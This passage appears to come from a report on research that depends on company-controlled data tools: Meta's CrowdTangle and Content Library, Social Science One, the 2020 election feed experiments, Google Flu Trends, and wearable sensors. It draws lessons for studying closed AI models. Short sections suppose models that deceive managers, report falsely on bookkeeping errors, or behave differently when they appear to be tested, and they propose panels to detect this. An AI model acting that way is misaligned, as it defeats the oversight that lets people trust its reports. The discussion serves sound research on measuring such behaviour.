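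These rules favour quantitative researchers who can code. CrowdTangle was usable "with zero programming skills", as Lena Frischlich, one of the library's early testers, told Columbia Journalism Review, whereas a humanities scholar now needs to hire a data scientist to use the API. Bruns and Vodden add that researchers usually cannot export a few hundred posts, label them by hand and import the labels for analysis. Nor can they easily combine Facebook posts with posts from another platform's clean room, so they have to analyse each set separately and compare only the totals.

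On the first of every month, Meta's clean room deletes the posts that researchers have retrieved, the files they have made from those posts and the results displayed in their notebooks, but keeps their code and graphics. Meta's *Data deletion* recommends running the queries again and warns that the new output "will not match exactly" the old, because some posts will no longer be visible. Approved research into systemic risks in the EU is exempt from the deletion.

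Researchers outside that exemption therefore cannot reanalyze the data after a month. A second team can apply for access and run the same code, but only on the data still in the library. Researchers at Social Media Lab, who tested the library in late 2023, also found no way to show the data to a journal's peer reviewers.

It is not known how much data a repeated query would lose on Facebook or Instagram. On TikTok, Bekavac and Mayer tracked posts that the platform had recommended to a second sockpuppet before the German election of February 2025. By 4 March, about 23% of the posts were gone. Only 54% of the political posts were still online, compared with 79% of the rest. If losses on Meta's platforms are at all similar, an election study rerun a few months later will miss many of the political posts it was meant to examine, much as the recovered tweets in Küpfer's test under-represented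 the most violent accounts.

### Comparing the two tools

The best-known comparison, by Proof News, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism and the Algorithmic Transparency Institute, appeared in *Columbia Journalism Review* in the summer of 2024. It found that the library had fewer features than CrowdTangle on eleven topics. For example, users could no longer follow a post's performance over time or track a chosen list of accounts, and the results did not link to the public posts. Some of these findings were soon out of date. *New Tools to Support Independent Research* (Clegg, 2023), a post that Meta kept updating, lists exact-phrase search among the additions announced on 9 August 2024, five days before CrowdTangle closed. Meta added dashboards within weeks of the closure.

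To find out whether CrowdTangle and the Meta Content Library gave the same results, researchers needed to run the same query in both, not just compare their features. No published study seems to have done this, although the tools overlapped for about nine months, from the library's opening in November 2023 to CrowdTangle's closure in August 2024. But only a few hundred researchers had access to the library in March 2024, and Meta was still changing it every few months.

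Testing the library against old CrowdTangle data is much harder now. A team that kept its CrowdTangle data cannot upload it to Meta's clean room, and the library cannot be searched by a post's web address or original ID number. The team could download the posts of large pages and compare them with its CrowdTangle data on its own computer, but the download would lack deleted posts and have newer engagement figures. The terms Meta published in December 2025 also forbid combining its data with other data without permission, and they let Meta end anyone's access at any time, with or without a reason.

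Some long-running projects stopped. A Canadian observatory had collected Facebook posts by politicians and news outlets since early 2022. *Building a Media Ecosystem Observatory from Scratch* (2025) reports that the observatory's Facebook data ends on 14 August 2024, because the clean room did not fit its system and it had no alternative ready. The team built a scraper for Instagram in time and has noticed no systematic differences since the switch, though it considers scraping more fragile. Fabio Giglietto at the University of Urbino, who had helped Roose with his list of popular posts, ran a system that looked for coordinated link-sharing and sent the results to fact-checkers three times a day. The library did not permit that kind of automatic export.

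Researchers who did move to the library could still draw wrong conclusions if they combined its data with their older numbers. Roose's list ranked posts by engagement. If a researcher continued it in 2025 with the library's most-viewed posts, Facebook might appear to have become more centrist, but the change could come entirely from the switch from engagement to views. Facebook had said in 2020 that a ranking by reach would look more centrist.

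The library's own data also have breaks over time. In November 2024 Meta lowered the follower minimum for personal accounts from 25,000 to 1,000, so a monthly count of posts about vaccines could have jumped even if people posted no more than before. The same release changed the default order of post search results from newest first to most viewed first. A query that matched more posts than the limit, currently 100,000, would then return a different set unless the researcher asked for the old order. A year later Meta redefined "verified" to include people who pay for a badge. Meta also retires old versions of the API, and in 2025 it gave about one month's notice each time.

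Meta published these changes with dates, so none of them is a silent update. A careful researcher can filter out the small accounts or restore the old sort order. CrowdTangle's users had no similar list of corrections to make when they moved to the Meta Content Library.

### When a developer recommends a newer model

When an AI developer retires a model, it usually recommends a newer one. This is reasonable advice for a business that wants its bookkeeping assistant to keep working. How much it helps a researcher depends on what the researcher used the old model for.

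Suppose a team has used a closed model for two years to identify deceptive replies from other models. If the developer retires it, the team loses its measuring tool, as CrowdTangle users did. But the team can compare the old tool with its replacement, which CrowdTangle users mostly could not do. It still has the replies and can have both models grade the same 500 while both are available. If the old model marks 60 as deceptive and the new one marks 75, the team can read the replies on which they disagree and work out why. Sixty days is plenty of time for this. The team can then correct for the difference in later years, at least for replies similar to those in the test.

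In research on misaligned behaviour, the model is more often the thing under study, and then the comparison with CrowdTangle does not hold. Any disagreement between CrowdTangle and the library would have come from the tools, whereas results from two models can differ because the models behave differently. Running the old and new models side by side before the old one is shut down is still worthwhile, because it rules out changed prompts or scoring as the cause of a difference. But the comparison covers only the prompts that the team ran on the old model before the shutdown.

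## Facebook's research partnerships and the 2020 election experiments

With CrowdTangle or the Meta Content Library, researchers could study what people posted. They could not learn what kinds of people had seen a post, or change someone's feed to find out what difference it made. For that they needed Facebook's active help, which the company gave to selected academics in two projects. The first supplied data, and the second let academics design experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. (Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021.)

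### Social Science One

Gary King, a political scientist at Harvard, and Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, founded Social Science One in 2018 as an intermediary between Facebook and academics who wanted its data. Facebook would provide the data, Social Science One would choose the researchers, and Facebook would have no right to approve their papers. In *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, King and Persily write that they expected the first release to take two months. It took twenty, most of them spent negotiating over privacy law with Facebook, which had just been fined $5 billion after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Facebook (2020) said it had spent more than $11 million and had over 20 full-time staff on the project.

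The data arrived in February 2020 and covered 38 million web addresses that people had shared publicly on Facebook more than 100 times between January 2017 and July 2019. For each address, researchers could see roughly how many people had viewed, clicked or shared it, broken down by country, age and gender and, for Americans, by estimated political leaning. No internet company had given academics figures on views before.

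The figures were rough because Facebook had added random noise to them, a technique called differential privacy, so that nobody could work out what any one person had done. *Cracking Open the European Newsfeed* (Rossi, Giglietto and Marino, 2023) reports that the noise on each view count had a standard deviation of 2,228. If 1,000 people in some group had viewed a link, the data might easily show 3,000, or a number below zero. These errors largely cancel out when a researcher adds up thousands of links, so the data was much better suited to broad questions than to narrow ones. The noise probably also made mistakes harder to spot, since a strange number could be due to noise alone.

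### The missing half of American users

In August 2021 Facebook published a Widely Viewed Content Report. Fabio Giglietto, the Urbino researcher who later lost his CrowdTangle-based warning system, compared the report with the Social Science One data. According to Engadget, he found that the two did not match and told Facebook.

On 10 September, Facebook explained that it had accidentally left out every American user without a detectable political leaning, about half of its US users. The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) broke the story and reported that, according to Facebook, the data on other countries appeared sound. By then researchers had been using the faulty data for about nineteen months. King told the *Washington Post*, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*, that at least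 110 researchers had received it and dozens of papers relied on it.

Smith (2021) reported in *Facebook accidentally gave misinformation about misinformation to researchers* that researchers said they had lost months of work and that some doctorates were at risk. Megan Squire, who studied online extremism at Elon University, counted 47 people on the call in which Facebook apologised. She said that all of their projects were in danger and that "some are completely destroyed".

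The missing people had no known political leaning, so their absence did more harm to claims about Americans in general than to comparisons of conservatives with liberals. The best-documented case is an addendum by Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2022) to their own earlier research note. They had been studying a different flaw in the data, the exclusion of links with fewer than 100 public shares, which they suspected of exaggerating the popularity of fake news. Fake news received 10% of the clicks on links in December 2018 in the faulty data and 7% in the corrected data, compared with 2.5% in data from Nielsen, a company that tracks what a panel of people do online. Their main finding therefore survived, although the exaggeration shrank from about fourfold to threefold.

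One researcher had wondered whether Facebook was undermining the research on purpose. The result from Allen and colleagues counts against this, because the error made Facebook look worse than it was. The error could also be fixed, because Facebook still held the full data and could issue a corrected version for researchers to reanalyse.

More than a hundred specialists had the data, and none seems to have noticed that half the country was missing until Facebook happened to publish something they could compare it with. They had no list of users to count and no independent total to check against. Persily called the episode a breach of Facebook's promises and said it showed why governments must force companies to share data, a step he and King had already recommended when they announced the release.

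### How the election project worked

The second project grew out of the first. Meta's own researchers proposed it in early 2020, and King and Persily recommended Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University to lead the outside team. Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram* reports that the two invited fellow members of Social Science One, and nearly all accepted. Seventeen academics worked with several dozen Meta employees on the project.

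The academics proposed the questions and the study designs. According to the project's announcement, the University of Texas at Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*, Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons. It could not censor findings, and the academic lead authors had the final say over the text. They also preregistered their designs, filing their hypotheses and planned analyses before they had results so that they could not later pick whichever analysis looked best. Velasco Rivera (2023), in *On-Platform Experimental Research on Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 Election*, counts more than a dozen such designs.

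Meta funded the research, but the academics refused any money from the company. Academics who work with a social media company often become its temporary employees, which lets them handle individual users' records. Because the election team refused Meta's money, they did not become employees and had no direct access to the data. They checked the code and sometimes watched Meta's researchers run it on a shared screen.

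Some researchers wanted to invent and test new features that might reduce polarisation, but Meta allowed only simple changes to the existing service, such as paying people to leave Facebook for a while or sorting their feeds differently.

### The chronological-feed experiment

Andrew Guess of Princeton and Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan of Stanford led the experiment that later caused the most argument. Facebook's algorithm normally decides which posts a user sees first. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group of users saw the newest posts first instead, while a comparison group kept the algorithm. More than 20,000 people took part on Facebook and more than 20,000 on Instagram. All had agreed to answer surveys and share data about their activity, and they were heavier users than most. Those who kept the algorithm spent 73% more time on the platforms each day than the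 average American user.

People with the chronological feed spent about a fifth less time on the platform than the comparison group, though still 37% more than average. The feed also changed what they saw.

| Type of content | Share of Facebook feeds | Change with chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Political | 13.5% | up 15.2% |
| From untrustworthy sources | 2.6% | up 68.8% |
| Uncivil | 3.2% | down 43% |

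On Instagram, content from untrustworthy sources rose by 22.1% and uncivil content did not fall.

After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in how extreme their views on issues were, how much they disliked the other party, or how much they knew about politics. Cunningham (2023) objects to calling this "no effect" and suggests reading it as no effect larger than about 0.03 standard deviations. If people's ratings of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100 had a standard deviation of 20 points, an effect of that size would be 0.6 points. The experiment was large enough to detect very small changes, so the null result is fairly informative about a three-month change in one person's feed.

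The paper appeared in *Science* in July 2023 with two others from the project, and a fourth appeared in *Nature*. The team had planned to publish in summer 2021.

### Facebook's emergency changes

During the experiment, Facebook also changed the algorithm that the comparison group used. Around the election it introduced 63 "break glass" measures, which the *Science* paper did not mention. These were emergency changes meant to slow the spread of inflammatory posts and false claims of voter fraud.

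In a letter to the same journal, *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) tried to estimate how much this mattered. They could check only because they had a later version of the Social Science One data, which they used to examine views of more than a thousand news outlets. From 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021, the share of news views that went to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower than in the surrounding months. Guess and colleagues had reported 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one (the 68.8% increase is the same gap, expressed relative to the algorithmic feed). Bagchi and colleagues argue that a considerable part of that gap may have come from the temporary measures, so readers could wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary algorithm protects people from misinformation.

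Their evidence has weaknesses, some of which they acknowledge. The 24% comes from comparing one period with others, without a control group, and much else changed after the election. A surge in false stories could have hidden part of the measures' effect. The two teams also defined "untrustworthy" differently. Bagchi and colleagues used an outside organisation's ratings of news outlets, while Guess and colleagues counted posts from any source with two or more reports against it.

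It is also unclear exactly when the measures applied. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes the twelve publicly known measures, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One demoted posts containing keywords about voter fraud and ended on 30 November. Others demoted posts that software rated as likely hate speech or incitement, more strongly the higher the rated likelihood, and ended in early December. Facebook reinstated several measures after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January, when the experiment was already over. The congressional committee received the full list with dates but never published it.

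In their reply, Guess and colleagues stood by their conclusions. They had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm Facebook was using at the time, and they agreed that readers should not extend the result to other periods. They had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. *Science* published an editorial on the matter alongside the letter.

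Whether the academics knew about the changes is disputed. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports that Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been forthcoming. Michael Wagner, the project's outside observer, told the editor that Facebook had announced changes publicly but that the research team had not discussed them widely. Anyone who read the news could therefore know that Facebook was doing something, so this was not a fully silent update. But the team would have needed the date and effect of each measure to account for it, and its paper gave neither. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, part of a later exchange with two of the project's academics, extends the complaint to the project's other original publications, none of which explicitly mentioned the measures.

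### How much of the result survives

The experiment ran for 91 days, of which 51 fell on or after 3 November. If the emergency measures caused the whole 24% drop, applied on all 51 days and did not affect the chronological feed, then without them the algorithmic feed would have contained about 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41%. For the gap to disappear, the measures would have had to cut untrustworthy content by about 73%, three times the estimate. This calculation is rough because it mixes two definitions of untrustworthy, but it suggests that the ordinary algorithm also showed people less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have, though by a smaller margin than the paper reported. Comparing the two groups before and after 3 November in the experiment's own data would be a better test.

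The finding on attitudes is harder to judge. The emergency measures strengthen it in one way, because they widened the difference in misinformation between the two groups and the groups' opinions still did not diverge. But the measures also suppressed hate speech and incitement in the comparison group. If Facebook's ordinary algorithm makes people angrier at their opponents, the experiment could have missed that effect because it tested a calmer version.

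Neither point affects the random assignment, so the result holds for the feeds people had in those three months. It does not establish whether social media polarises people in general. Stroud and Tucker say that the period may have been too short, or that the platforms may have had their effect years before. The participants' friends also kept their usual feeds, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if Facebook changed everyone's feed. Munger (2025), in *What Did We Learn About Political Communication from the Meta2020 Partnership?*, sees a tension in the project between precise estimates and knowledge that applies broadly.

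Meta was less careful in describing the results. Meta's Nick Clegg said the first four papers added to evidence that its platforms' key features do not alone cause harmful polarisation. *Science* objected to his interpretation. Wagner agreed with the journal and added that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause.

### "Independence by permission"

Wagner, a journalism professor at the University of Wisconsin, observed the project for three years. He attended more than 500 hours of meetings, interviewed 41 people, and read drafts, emails and reviewers' comments. His assessment, "Independence by Permission", appeared in *Science* with the project's first papers. He found the research rigorous and trustworthy but concluded that nobody should use the project as a model.

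He explained why in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. He thinks such research is truly independent only if the company is not the sole funder and the academics have the raw data, can learn from insiders how the platform works, and set the order of the work. In this project, Meta was the sole funder and the academics did not have the raw data.

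On the third, former Meta employees told Wagner that the company's researchers would answer a precise question truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer anything. In one incident that fits this description, researchers working on one of the *Science* papers asked for data on who was connected to whom, and understood that they could not have it. After the journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that they could have used a different kind of network data, which another team on the project had. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding.

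Meta's researchers suggested finishing the feed experiments first. They also expected those papers to show the smallest effects, and the resulting headlines were favourable to Facebook. Experiments are quicker to analyse than the project's other studies and easier to place in a leading journal, so the academics might well have chosen the same order unprompted, though a cynic would see a plan in Meta's suggestion. The academics did resist Meta when it mattered to them. They kept its press office out of their discussions, and when Meta wanted to release Clegg's statement before the papers came out, they objected and Meta waited.

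Columbia Journalism Review reports that, according to Wagner and several of the researchers, Meta supplied virtually all the data the researchers requested and did not try to influence the results. Wagner's main complaint is that Meta decided whether there would be a project, in which country, and with which few people. Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023) quotes his conclusion that independence by permission "is not independent at all". Jackson noted that by autumn 2024 there was no equivalent partnership for that year's election.

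The partnership can be defended because the experiments could not have happened without it. In 2020 no outsider could have changed the feeds of thousands of Facebook users, linked the change to repeated surveys and recorded what each person saw. Wagner accepts this. The academics also had more control than a company's own researchers would have, and because the study designs were registered, Meta had little chance to bury an awkward result unnoticed.

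That argument is now somewhat weaker. In 2025 *Science* published an experiment that reranked people's social media feeds without the platform's cooperation, and found that changing how much partisan hostility they saw altered their feelings toward the other party. Tucker co-wrote a commentary on it. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, introduces his commentary by noting that such experiments generally need the platform's collaboration, which it rarely gives. An outside method cannot reproduce everything the 2020 team did, but it lets researchers test at least some questions that Meta would rather not test.

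### Working with an AI developer on its own models

AI developers also invite selected academics and evaluation groups to study their models, often before release. The Facebook projects are a useful guide to what can go wrong, but researchers who study AI start from a stronger position because they can already run experiments on a released model through its API. The hypothetical team described earlier could randomly decide which of its 500 prompts include a manager's threat, and the developer would only have to sell it access. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* treats platforms as unusual because they have exclusive access to their data, while academics who study other industries can often generate their own. Research on the behaviour of released models is closer to research on those other industries.

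Researchers would need a partnership with the developer to study an unreleased model, earlier versions from the same training run, the model without its filters, or logs of how the public uses it. This access matters a great deal for studying misaligned behaviour. With the API alone, researchers can show that a model deceives a fictional manager, but they cannot find out when in training it began to do so or how often it deceives real managers.

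Suppose the developer agrees to let the team compare the model with and without a new safeguard over three months. Halfway through, after a bad news story, its engineers rewrite the hidden system prompt for all users. They may not be thinking about the study, just as Facebook was presumably thinking about the election. The baseline for the comparison would then change partway through the study. Registering the study in advance would not help, because registration commits only the researchers to a plan. It would help if the developer agreed to give the team a dated record of every change to the model, its instructions and its filters. If the team also stores the date of every reply, it can analyse the periods before and after the change separately. It could also run a small fixed set of prompts every day to help detect changes missing from the record.

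Giglietto's discovery suggests further checks. If the developer supplies a sample of conversations, the team should ask which users are missing from it and compare the totals with any figures the company has published. If the developer provides a special connection to the model, the team can send some of the same prompts from an ordinary paid account. A difference would give the team a reason to ask questions, though it would not prove bad faith. Because company staff may answer only what they are asked, it is also worth asking whether anyone at the company knows of something that would change how the team reads the results.

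Publication terms matter more for closed AI models than they did for Facebook, because a model may well be unavailable by the time the results are published. The 2020 election papers took nearly three years to appear, but Facebook was still running. A research partner therefore needs the right to publish the model's replies as well as the conclusions. Even a short list of permitted vetoes could be a problem. Meta could refuse a study design on privacy or legal grounds. An AI developer can also cite security, and it would have a plausible reason to do so if the study tested how a model behaves without its safeguards.

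## Google Flu Trends and the changing search engine beneath it

The absence of half of Facebook's American users from the data could go unnoticed for nineteen months because researchers had almost nothing to compare the data with. Google Flu Trends, a free service that estimated flu levels from Google searches, was just as closed, but anyone could check its estimates against official figures every week. Google launched it in November 2008 and stopped publishing new estimates in August 2015.

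The official figures come from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency. Nearly 3,000 healthcare providers tell the CDC each week how many of their patients have a flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. The CDC publishes the share of all visits that were for flu-like illness, usually one to two weeks late. Google wanted to estimate the same share without the delay.

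### How Google chose 45 searches

Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, a team from Google and the CDC, described the method in *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (*Nature*, 2009). They started with weekly counts of the 50 million most common American searches between 2003 and 2008. They divided each count by the total number of searches in the same place and week, so that growth in Google's popularity wouldn't be mistaken for a rise in flu. Then they tested how well each search alone would have tracked the CDC's figures in nine regions. To score highly, a search had to do well across all nine, which was much less likely to happen by chance than matching one.

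The team ranked the searches by score and combined them, starting with the highest. Estimates for weeks left out of the fitting were best with the top 45, all of which had some connection to flu. Adding the 81st, "oscar nominations", made the estimates much worse. Searches about high school basketball also reached the top 100, because the basketball and flu seasons coincide.

A single formula turned searches into an estimate of doctor visits:

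logit(P) = β0 + β1 × logit(Q) + ε

P is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, and Q is the share of all searches that match one of the 45 queries. The logit of a share x is ln(x / (1 − x)). The team estimated β0 and β1 from past data, and ε is the remaining error. If β1 were 1, doubling a small Q would raise the estimate of P from 2% to about 3.9%, whatever had caused the extra searches.

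The estimates had an average correlation with the CDC's figures of 0.90 in the 128 weeks used for fitting and 0.97 in 42 later weeks. Ginsberg and colleagues presented the system as a supplement to official surveillance and warned that a panic among healthy people could inflate its estimates.

### Too low in 2009, too high from 2011

Swine flu reached the United States in spring 2009, and Google Flu Trends largely missed its first wave. In *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, another paper by Google and CDC staff, Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011) reported a correlation of 0.29 between Google's estimates and recorded flu-like illness from March to August. Searches about flu complications, including the misspelling "pnumonia", had made up 42% of the model's search volume, and people made fewer of them than the level of illness would have suggested. In *Reassessing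 Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) reported that flu-like illness accounted for 14.3% of emergency department visits in New York City in the worst week, while Google's estimate for New York State peaked at 1.4%.

In September 2009 Google introduced a new model with about 160 searches, only 11 of them from the old list. It also replaced the published estimates for earlier years with the new model's. These tracked the first wave closely, which was to be expected because Google had fitted the model to those months. Olson and colleagues assessed the fitted years separately from the later ones. Nationally, the new model accounted for 94% of the variation in the official figures in the fitted years and 73% afterwards.

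The new model erred in the other direction, overestimating flu. In January 2013 Keith Winstein at MIT plotted Google's estimates against the CDC's, both of which were free to download. His chart, *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity* (Winstein, 2013), showed a gap of 6.3 percentage points. Google's account of the episode, *Google Disease Trends* by Copeland, Romano and colleagues, gives 10.56% for the same week against the CDC's 4.52%, a slightly smaller gap, probably because the CDC had revised its figure upwards.

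The estimates had been too high for much longer. In March 2014, David Lazer, Ryan Kennedy, Alessandro Vespignani and Gary King, who later co-founded Social Science One, reported in *Science* that Google had overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up published the same month, repeats this figure. In the first week of 2012 the estimate was about 65% too high, but few people noticed because flu was rare that winter and the gap was only about one percentage point.

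Correlation, Google's preferred measure of accuracy, would not have revealed the problem either, because two series can rise and fall together even when one is consistently too high. In the 2012–13 season, Google's estimates peaked at 10.6% and the CDC's figures at 6.1%, yet Olson and colleagues found that the estimates accounted for 90% of the week-to-week variation in the CDC's figures.

### Overfitting or a changed search engine?

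The *Science* analysis attributed Google Flu Trends' errors to Google's method and to changes in its search engine. The researchers objected that Google had looked for the best matches among 50 million searches with only 1,152 data points (128 weeks in nine regions). This invites overfitting, where a model picks up coincidences in past data that do not continue. Some searches could have tracked winter rather than flu, and a model that relied on them would fail when flu arrived in spring, as it did in 2009.

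Google also ignored the CDC's latest reports when making its estimates. Flu levels usually change gradually, so a report from two weeks ago is a good guide to this week. In the *Science* comparison, Google's estimates were wrong by 0.486 percentage points on average. A forecast from earlier CDC reports and the time of year was wrong by 0.311, and a forecast combining the CDC and Google data was wrong by 0.232. This part of the criticism is solid because anyone can repeat the comparison using public figures. Overfitting is harder to prove without the list of searches, and the 2009 failure could also have come from a real change in what sick people searched for.

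The second cause was Google's changes to its search engine. In June 2011 Google began suggesting additional searches alongside its results. Someone who searched for flu might now click on a suggested search about treatments. If that search was on Google's secret list, Q went up even though nobody else had fallen ill, and the formula estimated more doctor visits. In February 2012 Google also began showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as fever or cough, which may have led more of them to look up the difference between flu and a cold. Lazer's team found that searches about flu treatments, and about telling flu from a cold, closely followed the errors in Google's estimates.

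The evidence is circumstantial, although the timing fits and the mechanism is plausible. Google reported 86 changes to its search engine in June and July 2012 alone, so some change will precede almost any error. The researchers also did not know whether the searches they had identified were in the model. A proper test would compare typed searches with clicked suggestions, or people who saw the suggestions with people who did not, and only Google had the records to do this. Lazer and colleagues say only that the changes were likely part of the explanation.

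Copeland and colleagues at Google suggest that the model erred in 2012–13 because heavy news coverage of flu led worried people to search. Their software removed sudden jumps in searches, but it was designed for jumps of a few days, and this one lasted all season. Lazer and colleagues reply that news coverage does not explain the errors of 2011–12. They add that the model had handled the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and swine flu, which were probably bigger stories. This second reply is weaker than it looks, because Google had chosen the model's search terms using data from both periods. Cook and colleagues had also left two weeks of spring 2009 out of their accuracy figures because of the media attention.

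Both explanations could be true, since a frightened reader who searches for flu will also see Google's suggestions. Outsiders could tell from the CDC's figures that the estimates were wrong, but not which explanation was right.

### Why nobody could repeat the calculation

Ginsberg and colleagues published the topics of the 45 searches and how many fell under each, but not the searches themselves. Google never released the underlying search counts either, so outsiders could assess the accuracy of the finished estimates but could not reproduce them.

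Google kept its list of searches secret with some reason, because publishing the whole list might have ruined the service. When *The New York Times* mentioned one of the searches in 2008, people immediately began using it more. The risk remained after Google replaced the model in 2009. Cook and colleagues report that the 11 searches Google kept from the old model made up half of the new model's search volume. But Google could have published the searches it dropped, which no longer affected the estimates. Privacy is a weaker reason for the secrecy, because weekly totals for common searches don't identify anyone.

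Google offered a public tool, Google Correlate, which listed the searches that best matched a series of numbers, and advertised it as the way it had built Flu Trends. But Correlate only had national data, whereas Google had selected the Flu Trends searches by region, and Correlate returned none of the sample searches in Google's papers.

Even the published estimates were unreliable as a record. Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's estimates for earlier years contained the 2008 model's estimates. They could confirm this only because the Internet Archive had kept an old copy of Google's website. For one week in October 2013, the main page listed 1.405% and another file listed 0.328%, supposedly from the same model. The team never found out why the figures differed. Google's feedback form led to a page stating that nobody would reply, and Copeland and colleagues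 had listed only "google.org" as a contact.

### Corrections, closure and open methods

Google changed the model again in 2013. Copeland and colleagues describe two improvements, a way to dampen surges caused by news and a statistical method that gives each search its own weight. But Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, wrote that Google had only retrained the model with its original method, so it isn't clear which correction Google used in its public estimates. The 2013–14 estimates were better, but still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and about 30% too high at the peak.

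Google finally built a model for 2014–15 that used CDC reports as they came in. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, found no marked improvement over the earlier models. Google ended the public service in August 2015. In *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), it announced that it would give search data to selected institutions, including Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and the CDC, to build their own models, and that past estimates would stay online. Google told MobiHealthNews (*Google Flu Trends website shuts down*) that it had not lost confidence in the data's accuracy.

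Researchers soon did better with public data. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou, 2015) combined search data from Google's public tools with earlier CDC reports. Its method, ARGO, recalculates its weights every week from the previous two years of data, so a search term that stops tracking flu soon loses influence. The table compares typical errors, scaled so that repeating last week's CDC figure has an error of 1.

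| Method | March 2009 to July 2015 | 2012–13 season |
|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 2.22 | 4.45 |
| Previous three CDC reports | 0.96 | 1.19 |
| Google Flu Trends plus those reports | 0.91 | 1.28 |
| ARGO | 0.61 | 0.69 |

Yang and colleagues calculated ARGO's estimates afterwards, but used only CDC reports available at the time. The results suggest that the searches contained useful information and that Google had used it badly. Kandula and Shaman, who work at Columbia, one of Google's chosen partners, reach a similar conclusion. They corrected Google's estimates using the previous three weeks of data, which reduced the average squared error by 44% outside the 2012–13 season. In 2012–13 the correction reduced the error from 5.75 to 0.62, which would have prevented the embarrassment, but a forecast from CDC reports alone did better, at 0.43.

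Even an open method can depend on unstable data. Yang and colleagues downloaded the same searches from Google Trends, Google's public tool for search volumes, on 25 days in April 2015, and the numbers varied. They warn that changes to the search engine would affect ARGO too. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, list announced changes to Google's data systems in 2011, 2016 and 2022. They also noticed an apparently unannounced change in early 2024, when the number of zeros in their data rose by 40%. A zero marks a search too rare for Google to report. Adding the raw data to a forecast of flu hospitalisations made it worse, while adding a cleaned version made the national forecast 58% more accurate. Google's own staff can avoid some of these problems. Mulc and Steele (2024), in *Compressing Search with Language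 Models*, estimated American flu rates from Google's internal search records alone. Their estimates were about as accurate as those of the best existing methods, or better, but outsiders cannot check them without access to the records.

### What could play the CDC's part for a closed model?

The CDC's count was a good check on Google's flu estimates because Google could not alter its data, which came from doctors' offices, and because the count continued while Google replaced its model three times. It worked as a check even though it includes illnesses that are not flu and the CDC revises it for weeks.

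Nobody publishes a comparable count of how closed AI models behave in ordinary use. Suppose the invented team's figure of 12% deceptive replies is too high because its prompts were unusually provocative. A second team using different prompts might discover this, but it would still be testing the model through the same company's service. If the model behaves differently when it appears to be under test, both teams' figures will be wrong in the same direction. Using another closed model to judge the replies adds a second instrument that a company can change, much as the maker of a fitness band can change its formula. The developer could publish a rate from its own logs, but it would then be checking itself.

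The nearest equivalent to the CDC's network would be a panel of businesses that already use the model. Suppose 200 firms use it for bookkeeping, and each month human accountants check 50 randomly chosen entries at every firm. If they find 200 errors that the model had seen, and it had reported falsely on 24 of them, the false-report rate is 12%, with a likely range of roughly 8% to 17% if the firms are similar. The panel could publish its whole method without repeating Google's problem with the leaked search, because nobody would know in advance which entries the accountants would pick. If the panel ran for years, a sudden jump in the rate could also reveal an unannounced update to the model.

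The count would be harder to make than the CDC's because a firm may never notice a well-hidden false report, whereas a patient knows they have seen a doctor. Researchers will also not be able to tell from the accounts whether the model was deceptive or merely confused. Firms that volunteer may be unusually careful. Researchers would learn almost nothing from a panel of this size about behaviour that occurs once in a million tasks, including some of the behaviour that worries them most.

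For more common behaviour, a panel would let researchers check whether laboratory tests predict anything outside the laboratory. Since 2013 the CDC has run an annual contest in which teams submit flu forecasts before the official figures exist. Teams that test closed models could similarly use their prompts to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, and publish the estimate before the accountants report.

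## Wearable sensors with secret or changing formulas

Health researchers who use commercial wrist sensors face much the same problem as users of Google Flu Trends, usually without an official count to check against. The sensor records movement or pulse, and a formula turns the recording into minutes of exercise or hours of sleep. The manufacturer may keep the formula secret, change it, or both. *Smart Devices and Multimodal Systems for Mental Health Monitoring*, a review from January 2026, found that 23 of the studies it covered (39%) relied on measures from undisclosed formulas.

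### One Apple Watch, exported twice

JP Onnela, a biostatistician at Harvard, normally prefers research-grade devices, but a project with hospital neurosurgeons led him to examine a consumer one. He looked at its data on heart-rate variability, the variation in time between heartbeats, measured in milliseconds. He described the result in Beiwe's *exporting the same data from a wearable twice doesnt give you the same data*.

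One volunteer had collected this data with an Apple Watch since December 2018. An app called Health Auto Export extracted the volunteer's records from the watch's database on 5 September 2020 and again on 15 April 2021. Both files covered the same 640 days, all of which had passed by the first export, so the figures for those days should have been identical.

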